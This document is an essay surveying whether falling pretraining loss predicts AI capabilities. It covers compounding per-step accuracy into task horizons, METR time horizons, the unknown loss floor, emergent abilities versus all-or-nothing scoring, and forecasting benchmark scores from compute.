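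To estimate when artificial general intelligence might arrive, Aschenbrenner proposed expressing the uncertainty in orders of magnitude instead of years. If it needs between two and ten more of them, ten would take most of a century at the pace of Moore's law. At five every four years, ten would take eight years, so the whole range falls within a decade. Aschenbrenner expected progress to slow to a "slow slog" after the early 2030s, once a single computing cluster cost up to a trillion dollars and budgets could hardly grow faster than the economy.

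OpenAI's loss fell unevenly, not at the steady pace this method might suggest. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Abilities kept rising, as Aschenbrenner had forecast, but at OpenAI they rose mostly through unhobbling, which he had called the hardest part to quantify.

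### Why better compression might bring every other ability

Jakub Pachocki argued in November 2026 that "the main way new surprising capabilities emerge is by progress on compression" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*). He therefore considers tracking how quickly developers train better compressors key to understanding how AI advances. If he is right, that might explain why one curve matters for so many abilities.

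Suppose a text contains "17 × 23 =" followed by the answer. A model that can only narrow the answer down to 300 equally likely numbers incurs a penalty of 5.7 nats, while one that can multiply incurs almost none. Skill also lowers the penalty on the next step of a proof or the next line of a program, so training a model to compress text can push it toward arithmetic, logic and programming without anyone choosing those skills as targets. As Greene describes it, the hope behind pretraining is that regularities learned from one text will help the model predict others.

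If this is right, a forecaster does not need a separate theory for each ability. Pachocki extrapolates this way. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he admits that he does not know what they will be. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's response that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki could accept that and still be right that better compression brings new abilities, but it leaves him little basis for predicting how large the next step will be.

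Other evidence supports a weaker version of the claim. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds that OpenAI's log-perplexity tracks the perceived real-world performance of its models remarkably well, although the metric measures how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. In Raschka's account, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training helps the model access it, and the surrounding software helps the model apply it. Raschka would still like the chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. A fall in loss over time could reflect better algorithms or just much more compute.

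Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress doesn't show up in the loss. He used open-weight models, which anyone can download, and measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Among models with the same perplexity, meaning they compressed text equally well, scores rose over time 52 percent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If ability depended only on compression, reasoning models built on equally good compressors would score the same regardless of when they came out. The result held whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or mixed training data.

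A forecaster who looked only at loss would have missed about half the improvement in these models. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' closed models. The finding also doesn't show that half of AI progress is unrelated to compression. Post-training could supply half of each year's gain and still depend on a good pretrained model, and developers can post-train one model on text written by another that compresses better.

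### Three assumptions and a loop

A forecast of steady progress based on the loss curve assumes that:

1. the inputs keep growing exponentially;
2. equal proportional falls in loss bring equal steps of ability;
3. each step is worth enough to pay for the next.

These assumptions can fail separately, as Branwen's list of what might have gone wrong in 2024 showed. Leon Lang points out that even when a lower loss improves performance, the gains may come too slowly to justify the cost of more scaling.

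The assumption about proportional falls also depends on the floor. Under the corrected version of the 2022 formula, three successive tenfold increases in compute, starting from a model like Chinchilla, reduce the total loss by about 2.7, 1.8 and 1.2 percent, but each removes the same share of the loss above the floor. Under this formula, progress is therefore steady only if ability depends on the loss above the floor.

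The assumptions about inputs and value support each other. People invest because they expect valuable models, the investment pays for more compute, and the compute produces the models that are supposed to justify the investment. Altman links the two assumptions when he infers continued investment from super-exponential value. Investors' belief in the forecast can therefore help make it true, as long as the results do not disappoint them.

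Suppose each model costs ten times as much as the last, and the first earns three times its cost.

| Model | Cost | Revenue if it rises tenfold | Revenue if it rises fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Third | 100 | 300 | 75 |
| Fourth | 1,000 | 3,000 | 375 |

If revenue rises tenfold from one model to the next, every model is profitable, but the first brings in 3 and the second costs 10, so the developer needs outside money at every stage. To do without it, each model would have to bring in at least as much as the next one costs. If revenue rises only fivefold, the first two models are profitable and the third loses money. An investor who checked only whether the second model was profitable would have had no warning of this, and the loss curve could be identical in both cases.

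The loop can therefore break while the scaling law still holds. Competition may push prices down until customers keep most of the benefit, or revenue may arrive so late that investors lose patience. The price cuts that Altman welcomes attract customers but reduce what each one pays for the same use. Better algorithms help the loop by making the next step cheaper. The loss curve cannot show whether value rises fast enough, so economic data is needed to determine that.

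### A straight line on which scale?

Intelligence has no agreed unit, so whether its growth looks steady depends on the scale. Three possible scales rank the same series of models in the same order but give different rates of improvement. Under the 2020 law, improvement is steady when measured by the negative logarithm of the loss, speeds up by Ord's measure, and slows down when measured by the fall in loss itself.

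Aschenbrenner's comparison with schoolchildren has this problem too. Nobody knows whether the distance from preschooler to high schooler equals the distance from high schooler to leading scientist. In a note, Aschenbrenner says that finding consistent trends on benchmarks is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". He cites OpenAI's GPT-4 results, which showed a consistent trend on programming problems across a millionfold range of compute once the company plotted the average logarithm of the pass rate. Such a graph can be useful if it predicts how later models perform. But if someone chose the scale because it makes the line straight, the straightness isn't evidence that intelligence grows in equal steps.

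The best reply is that scores on many separate scales have risen together. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models improved at school exams, programming, competition mathematics and reading comprehension, on tests that different people wrote for different purposes. Changing the units cannot turn a general decline into a general rise. This shows that the improvement was real and broad, but not that the steps were equal. A test with a maximum score usually gives an S-shaped curve, because models first fail almost everything, then improve quickly, and finally have few questions left to get right.

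MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students, shows what a forecast based on scale alone can miss. When it came out in 2021, the best models solved about 5 percent of the problems. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," the paper that introduced it, judged that bigger budgets and models would be "impractical" for achieving strong mathematical reasoning if trends continued, and said that new algorithms would probably be necessary. By mid-2022 the best score was about 50 percent, which Google's Minerva reached by answering each question 64 times and choosing the most common answer. Aschenbrenner counts this as a defeat for the skeptics. The paper was partly right, since the result relied on a new method as well as a large model, but it did not anticipate such a result so soon.

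## The case that the last small gains in loss matter most

Altman's forecast depends on each step in intelligence being worth more than the last, but he never explained why it would be. There are two arguments for it. First, small gains in accuracy compound over a long task, so a model that makes half as many mistakes can finish a job about twice as long. Second, nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, and near that floor a tiny fall in loss may remove most of the remaining avoidable error.

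### How small gains compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that has to get a series of steps right. If it gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets t steps in a row right with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can manage at that rate:

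t = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at a 50% success rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When a model's accuracy per step is close to 100 percent, the number of steps in a task it can complete half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step. Improving from 90 to 99 percent accuracy adds 9 points to a single-step score, and improving from 99 to 99.9 percent adds only 0.9, but each improvement makes the task length about ten times longer.

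The formula also gives the accuracy needed for a given length. If the length doubles with every new model, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, the single-step accuracies needed are about 50, 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99 percent. Someone who looked only at a single-step test would see gains of 21, 13, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points and might well conclude that the technology had little room left to improve, which is the illusion in the paper's title.

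Yann LeCun had already drawn a pessimistic conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Under these assumptions, a model with any fixed accuracy below 100 percent will fail if the task is long enough. Sinha and colleagues instead hold the success rate fixed and let the accuracy improve.

The phrase "exponential improvements" in their abstract, which refers to length, is easy to misread. Compounding makes a small gain more useful without reducing the compute needed to achieve it. Length is close to the reciprocal of the error rate, the same construction as Ord's a = 1/L. If the error rate per step fell in proportion to the loss above the floor, doubling the length would take about 50 to 90 times the compute under the 2022 formula, so length would grow exponentially over time only as long as compute did.

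### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Long tasks usually mix planning, knowledge and execution. To isolate execution, the team gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model was given a word and had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. The team tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

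All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, the chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 percent would have taken 69 turns to fall that low. Bigger models lasted much longer, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink, though the team tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

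Accuracy also fell as the task went on, contrary to the assumption behind the formula. The cause might have been the growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers in the history with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the model made. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

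Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suspect that it comes from pretraining. A model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums may be another wrong sum. If so, better prediction could make this problem worse.

Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The team suggests this is because reinforcement learning rewards models for succeeding rather than for continuing the text plausibly, or because their earlier reasoning is removed from the text between turns. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

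A second experiment measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds here, GPT-5's accuracy per step was about 99.99 percent and Gemini's about 99.8 percent, a difference that would be hard to detect with a few hundred single-step questions. Newer models have replaced all four, but the example shows that a short test can fail to reveal an eighteenfold difference in how long a task models can complete.

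A spreadsheet can do this task perfectly, and the researchers describe success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. They also counted any mistake as failure, although someone writing a program can often run it, notice that something is wrong and fix it.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

METR, the evaluation organization, has data on more realistic work from 170 tasks in areas such as software engineering and cybersecurity. It timed people on the tasks, then measured how often AI agents completed them. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. Each agent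 then has a half-life, equal to its 50 percent time horizon, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps.

The model predicts that an agent's 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes at 80 percent and 59 minutes at 50 percent, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The model also predicts that the 99 percent horizon is a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, and that each further nine of reliability divides it by ten. When horizons were doubling every seven months, this implied that 99 percent reliability lagged 50 percent reliability by about four years. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that KIberblick reports from METR's November 2026 update, the lag is just under two years.

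The good fit suggested that agents fail whenever one part of a task fails, and seldom recover. People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6 percent at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20 percent. Perhaps people are better at repairing earlier mistakes. The group may also have included people of very different ability, with the strongest accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

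In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k, for how the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. The chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

where T is the 50 percent horizon. With k = 1 the risk is constant, and with a lower k it falls over time. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The parameter changes the predictions a great deal at both ends:

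| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of T | 99% | 96% | 88% |
| One tenth of T | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| T | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times T | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents are therefore better at very long tasks than the half-life model implied, and worse at short ones. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is ten hours, its 99 percent horizon is about nine minutes under constant risk, but about half a minute under a Weibull model with k = 0.6. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99 percent horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull's. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability, which much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

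Compounding still holds after the correction and may be stronger. If the risk of failure really falls during a task, with k = 0.6, halving it at every moment multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2. But the decline may come from averaging across tasks. METR's collection probably includes some tasks that are harder per minute than others, and if agents fail those early, the overall risk appears to fall even though it is constant within each task. In that case, halving the risk doubles the horizons, as before.

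An agent's ability to fix its own mistakes matters more for the forecast. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten, its effective failure rate is 0.1 percent, and it has an even chance of completing 693 steps instead of 69. Its time horizon grows tenfold with no change in its accuracy per step. A steep rise in time horizons therefore doesn't prove that small gains in accuracy are compounding, because agents may have become better at noticing their mistakes.

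### How much of the loss is left to remove

The second argument applies even to short tasks. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and a newer model about 0.76. The fall of 0.15 is about a sixth of the total loss. But a model can only ever remove the part above the floor, and how much of that has gone depends on a number nobody has:

| If the floor is | Above the floor at 0.91 | Above the floor at 0.76 | Share removed | Share of the rest removed by a further fall to 0.69 |
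|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 25% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% | Impossible |

The last column uses the middle of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities. The fall from 0.76 to 0.69 is less than half the size of the previous fall, which started from GPT-4. It would remove a modest share of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but nearly as large a share as the previous fall if the floor is 0.6. According to KIberblick, Pachocki acknowledges that the floor is unknown and that small improvements close to it would amount to large jumps.

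More careful measurement won't settle the matter. Any loss a model has reached sets an upper limit on the floor, but a lower limit would require proof that the text contains no further pattern. *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) explains that no general method can supply such a proof. For example, the digits of π, starting about a hundred places after the decimal point, look random. A predictor that didn't recognize them would have a loss of 2.3 nats per digit, yet a short program can generate them all, so the true floor is zero.

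Estimates of the floor for English vary accordingly. In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated the floor at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. By early 2024 the winning entry in a contest to compress part of Wikipedia had shown that the floor for that text was no higher than about 0.9, and the trend among winners pointed to about 0.8. Liu converts Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 1.69 nats per token to 0.54 bits per character. None of these figures can be used to estimate the floor for OpenAI's code.

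### The final sliver

When loss is near its floor, even a tiny difference could matter if the abilities people care about depended on it. An early version of this idea comes from nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*. The writer, better known as nostalgebraist, ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-style models and had read tens of thousands of samples of their output.

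The post breaks the enthusiasts' case into four claims. First, more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. Second, the loss might fall all the way to the floor. Third, a model that reached the floor would have a large fraction of all human abilities, since it would have to predict the next line of a textbook on advanced mathematics or of a debate between leading economists. Fourth, the falling loss will make models smarter fast enough to matter. nost accepted the first three claims and doubted the fourth. The post suggests that most of the relevant abilities may be "locked away in the very last tiny sliver of loss", a difference too small to distinguish from noise without far more test data.

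This case was hypothetical, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult inference, and learning to make it cuts a model's loss on that token from 5 nats to almost nothing. The average loss falls by 0.0005, which is one three-hundredth of the drop from 0.91 to 0.76. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data, so a change that small might well not be visible on its chart.

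The same post also gives a good argument against the view that the last small gains in loss matter most. Because the penalty is logarithmic, raising the probability of the right token from 1 to 2 percent lowers the loss by as much as raising it from 50 to 100 percent. Training therefore rewards a model for improving whatever it does worst. nost expected every skill to appear early in a rough form and then improve gradually, with hardly any sudden jumps. If that is right, few new abilities will appear as the loss nears its minimum, and most of the remaining improvement will be in reliability.

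The compounding argument also applies to nost's impression that bigger models made sense for longer stretches before failing just as badly as small ones. In the post, nost treats this as a reason for disappointment. Sinha and colleagues would call it a longer horizon, which can decide whether an agent finishes a long job. The post also anticipated self-conditioning. In it, nost imagines a model that takes a math test by playing a student, so that after one stray mistake the "correct" thing to do is to repeat the mistake everywhere.

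The post's own forecast did badly. It predicted that future language models "won't be “smart” in any way that GPT-3 is not" and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. Yet KIberblick reports that OpenAI's model with a loss of about 0.76 solved one long-open mathematics problem after another. Later models had reinforcement learning as well as scale, though, and nost had stopped endorsing parts of the draft by the time it appeared.

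### The price of the sliver

A pessimist can agree that the last small gains in loss matter most and still conclude that the important abilities are out of reach. Under the 2022 formula, cutting the loss above the floor tenfold takes between about 400,000 and 3 million times the compute, depending on the fit. That is three GPT generations or a little more. Cutting it a hundredfold takes the square of those numbers, at least 160 billion times the compute, which no budget will cover without much better algorithms.

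Liu put a price on one version of this, using a forecasting method that Barnett and Besiroglu had proposed in 2023. A judge reads a text one token at a time and has to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If a person did, each token shifts the logarithm of the odds, on average, by the model's loss above the floor, L − E. A judge who wants odds of ten to one therefore needs about

ln(10) / (L − E)

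tokens. Halving the loss above the floor doubles the length of text over which the model can pass as human. Liu estimated GPT-4's loss above the floor at 0.14, so a perfect judge would need about 16 tokens. From an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a machine, Liu inferred that human judges need 5 to 14 times as many.

Liu calculated that extending this to a whole scientific paper that could pass peer review would have cost about 200 years of world economic output. Liu concluded that the first AGI would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT, but did not rule out AGI itself. The standard is also stricter than most work requires, since a model can write a correct proof in a style that no judge would mistake for a person's.

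### Accuracy on a step is not loss on text

Liu's formula is the most explicit link between loss and length, but it measures how long a model can imitate people, while Sinha and colleagues measure how long it can avoid mistakes. A forecaster who combines compounding with the loss curve has to assume that a lower loss on ordinary text means fewer errors per step, and neither argument establishes this.

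Loss depends on a model's confidence as well as on whether its top choice is right. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time and always 90 percent confident has a loss of 0.325. A model that is right 95 percent of the time but always 99.9 percent confident has a higher loss, 0.346, because its rare mistakes add so much. Choosing by loss would favor the first model, though the second could complete about twice as many steps with a 50 percent chance of making no mistakes. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that choosing by perplexity won't always select the more accurate model. If a new model is more confident, its accuracy must rise by a matching amount for it to have the lower perplexity.

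Averaging weakens the link further. Most tokens in a text don't determine whether a task succeeds, so the loss can fall because a model has learned to predict names or formatting, while its error rate at the steps that matter stays the same. The loss can also barely change when the model learns something essential.

The length of task a model can complete can change even when its pretraining loss stays the same. DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning version, R1, would occupy the same point on a chart of pretraining loss. Yet V3 failed at four additions in a single turn when it had to answer directly, while R1 managed more than a hundred.

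## Whether lower loss predicts higher test scores

A forecaster can extend the loss curve to predict how well a future model will guess the next token. To predict what the model will be able to do, the forecaster must also assume that test scores rise at a known rate as the loss falls. People were already arguing about this assumption in 2021, and researchers have since tested it on models of many sizes.

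### Was GPT-3 a surprise?

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, debated whether it would arrive gradually or in sudden leaps. They disagreed about what GPT-3, released the year before, had shown. Christiano, who expected gradual progress, thought GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. A commenter supported him with a chart of results on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection for measuring perplexity. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend by only one or two years of ordinary progress.

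Gwern Branwen replied that GPT-3's impact "had nothing whatsoever to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank". GPT-3 had impressed people with abilities that nobody had predicted from a chart, such as learning a new task from a few examples. Branwen saw no obvious reason why a model with a loss of 0.80 bits per character should be useful when one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.95 was a toy. In an imaginary interview, Branwen asked a forecaster when models would solve Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to), which ability would appear next, and how much economic value another 0.01 drop in loss would bring. The forecaster was willing to extrapolate the loss curve but could not answer any of these questions.

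Yudkowsky said this was part of why he had trouble betting with Christiano. He didn't care about a smooth graph of perplexity unless it was related in some known way to questions like Branwen's. Christiano answered that he was willing to use gradual trends to predict benchmarks, jobs and revenue. Other commenters found it suspicious that the smooth quantity was easy to measure and the jumpy one was not, and asked for a specific jump to bet on. One noted that people's ratings of a Google chatbot had improved almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell. Another compared perplexity with the density of transistors on a chip, a trend that nobody could have used to predict the iPhone but that was a good reason to expect large changes.

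Both descriptions of GPT-3 can be right, because the chart showed that its loss was close to the trend, while Branwen was talking about its abilities. The descriptions conflict only if abilities must improve smoothly whenever loss does.

### How a smooth loss can give a sudden score

Suppose that the score on some test depends on the loss L in this way:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(40(L − 2)))

The numbers are invented, but they give the usual S-shaped curve, which is steepest at a loss of 2.

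| Fall in loss | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 to 2.10 | 0.2% | 2% | 1.6 |
| 2.025 to 1.975 | 27% | 73% | 46 |
| 1.90 to 1.85 | 98% | 99.8% | 1.6 |

The loss falls by 0.05 in every row, and each fall multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 7.4. But the middle row adds almost thirty times as many points to the score as either of the others. Someone who tested the first two models on 100 questions would probably see no right answers from the first and one or two from the second, and might decide that the task was out of reach. A further fall in loss of about 0.13 would raise the score to 73 percent.

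Predicting the score requires knowing the loss at which scores rise most steeply. If that loss were 1.95 instead of 2, a model with a loss of 1.975 would score 27 percent instead of 73. The loss curve doesn't show where this point is, so a forecaster has to estimate it from the scores of earlier models, and scores near zero reveal very little about it.

Branwen suspected that the smooth perplexity curve was the average of hundreds or thousands of abrupt improvements. If so, the curve could stay on trend while a model gained an ability its users had never seen.

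*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. If such abilities were as common as the paper suggests, a forecast of loss would be little help in predicting what the next model could do.

### All-or-nothing scoring

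*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model has to add two numbers whose total has five digits, and it gets each digit right with probability p, it gets the whole total right with probability p^5, by the same compounding as in long tasks.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Wrong digits on average | Chance of getting the whole total right |
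|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one in each row. The chance of a completely correct total hardly changes at first, then rises sharply. If the loss per token falls smoothly as models grow, the number of wrong digits does too, but a researcher who gives credit only for perfect totals will see a sudden new ability.

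The team tested this by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the models seemed to gain the ability suddenly as they got larger, if the answer had four or five digits. When the team counted how many digits they would have to change to correct the same answers, the improvement was smooth. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. Those models were right so rarely that their accuracy had looked like zero on a shorter test.

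The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests that many laboratories had used. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that others had reported there appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. One required the model's answer to match the correct text exactly, and the other required the model to rank the correct option first. Apparent jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability the model assigns to each option. The researchers also created jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score.

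A forecaster who had measured small models' accuracy digit by digit could have predicted when larger models would start getting whole totals right. The jump still matters to users, because an accountant can't use a total with only four of its five digits correct.

Changing the score also doesn't remove every jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists tasks where sudden improvements remain, including modular arithmetic and translation from French to English. It also criticizes how the 2023 paper measures emergence, which is to divide the total improvement by the median step between models. Four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent get 85/10, or 8.5. That is too low to count as emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump.

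*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) also used scores that gave partial credit, on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. These scores still started to improve only when the loss fell below a certain threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), small models learned addition from different random starting points, and their results on longer sums fell into two clusters, even under a continuous score. If large models behave the same way, one training run at each size could show a jump that a second run would not. All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the reported jumps, and probably most of those on BIG-Bench, but some seem to be real changes in the models.

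### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast, even though the model only has to give the right option more probability than the others. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced where the predictability is lost. Using five model families and twelve benchmarks, they calculated how closely the result on each question tracked training compute.

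They started with the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, out of all the text it could have produced. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this figure had a correlation with compute of more than 0.75 for about 90 percent of the questions. They then ignored all text except the listed options, as the benchmark does, and rescaled the options' probabilities to add up to 100 percent. After this step, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong reduced the share further.

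Rescaling weakens the link between loss and score so much because the score then depends on the wrong options as well. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1 percent and the most likely wrong option 0.5 percent, with the rest spread over text that isn't on the list. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the correct option 3 percent and the same wrong option 4 percent. Its loss on the correct option is 1.1 nats lower, but it gets the question wrong.

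The wrong options on a good test are plausible, so a model that learns what a sensible answer looks like will give them more probability as well as the right one. The Brier score, which had smoothed the jumps in LaMDA's scores, has the same problem because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. The researchers suggest that forecasters might be able to fit separate scaling laws to those probabilities.

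### Evidence that scores follow loss

Average scores over many tests have been much easier to predict. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta, in six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. It tested copies saved at different points in training on 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, with two solved examples before each question.

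Models with the same perplexity had about the same average accuracy, whatever their size. Size and compute predicted accuracy less well. At equal compute, smaller models were usually more accurate than larger ones, which suggests that the larger ones had not yet trained for long enough.

The team also picked six tasks on which the finished models seemed to make a breakthrough. Accuracy on these rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. Accuracy climbed smoothly across the saved copies, so part of the apparent jump came from comparing only a few finished models. As models improved, they gave more probability to both right and wrong options, and accuracy rose when the gap between the two widened. But all the OPT models had trained on the same text, and results on single tasks fluctuated a lot.

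Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably With Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tried to predict results in advance. They trained 104 models, with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. Their forecast had two stages. They first used a version of the 2022 formula to get from compute to loss. Then they used a second formula to get from loss to the average share of wrong answers:

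Err(L) = ε − k · e^(−γL)

Here ε is the error rate of a very poor model, and k and γ determine how quickly errors decrease as the loss falls. The researchers fitted all three to small models, then forecast the results of a model with 6.9 billion parameters that took 20 times as much compute as all the small runs combined.

| Training text | Average of 17 tests | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
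|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The table shows how far each forecast was from the true error rate, as a share of that rate. If a model got 40 percent of the questions wrong, a forecast that was 80 percent off would be 8 or 72 percent. The forecasts for HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most sensible continuation of a passage, were sometimes that far off, while the average was never more than 3 percent off.

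The method is less precise than its best result suggests. When the researchers left the largest model out of the fit, the prediction error for RedPajama's average rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. They also chose the 17 tests from a set of 46 because a small model already scored at least 10 points above chance on each. This made sense for measuring a trend, but it excluded the tests on which a new ability was most likely to appear suddenly.

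Averaging helps partly because misses in opposite directions cancel out, and partly because it smooths out the S-curves. Suppose 1,000 tests follow the invented curve above, with centers spread evenly between losses of 2.5 and 1.5. In the middle of that range, each fall of 0.05 raises the average score by about 5 points, even though a single test can jump from 27 to 73 percent. Small errors in predicted loss matter much more on a single test. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of their larger models to within 0.7 percent. At a loss of 2, an error of that size can change the forecast score on the invented curve from 50 to 64 percent.

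### Predicting scores directly from compute

A forecaster who wants test scores may not need the loss at all. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens. They fitted accuracy on each of twelve benchmarks directly to compute:

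−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is the accuracy, adjusted so that guessing scores zero, C is the compute, and A and α differ from one benchmark to another. Suppose the left-hand side starts at 2.4 and halves with each tenfold increase in compute. Q rises from 9 percent to 30, 55, 74 and 86 percent, so the gains first grow and then shrink. The formula therefore produces an S-curve without a separate step for the loss.

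The team fitted the formula to smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The forecasts missed by 2 percentage points on average. The smallest miss was 0.5 points, on the science test SciQ, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. The direct forecasts were more accurate than two-stage forecasts on the same models, which predict the loss first, because an error in the predicted loss carries over into the predicted score.

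This is much better than Gadre and colleagues managed on single tests, but the range was far shorter than the step from one GPT generation to the next. Krajewski and colleagues also left out results less than 5 points above chance when fitting the formula, because these were too noisy. As an example of a longer-range forecast, they cite OpenAI, which used models with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its overall performance on a set of programming problems, although results on individual problems didn't always improve with scale.

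*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the formula with a neural network that predicts a model's later scores from its earlier ones. The network also receives the model's losses on individual tokens, because an average can hide which kinds of text the model has learned to predict. Across 66 tasks, its forecasts were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-curve. The method may find patterns that no simple formula would capture, but it can't make a forecast without earlier scores.

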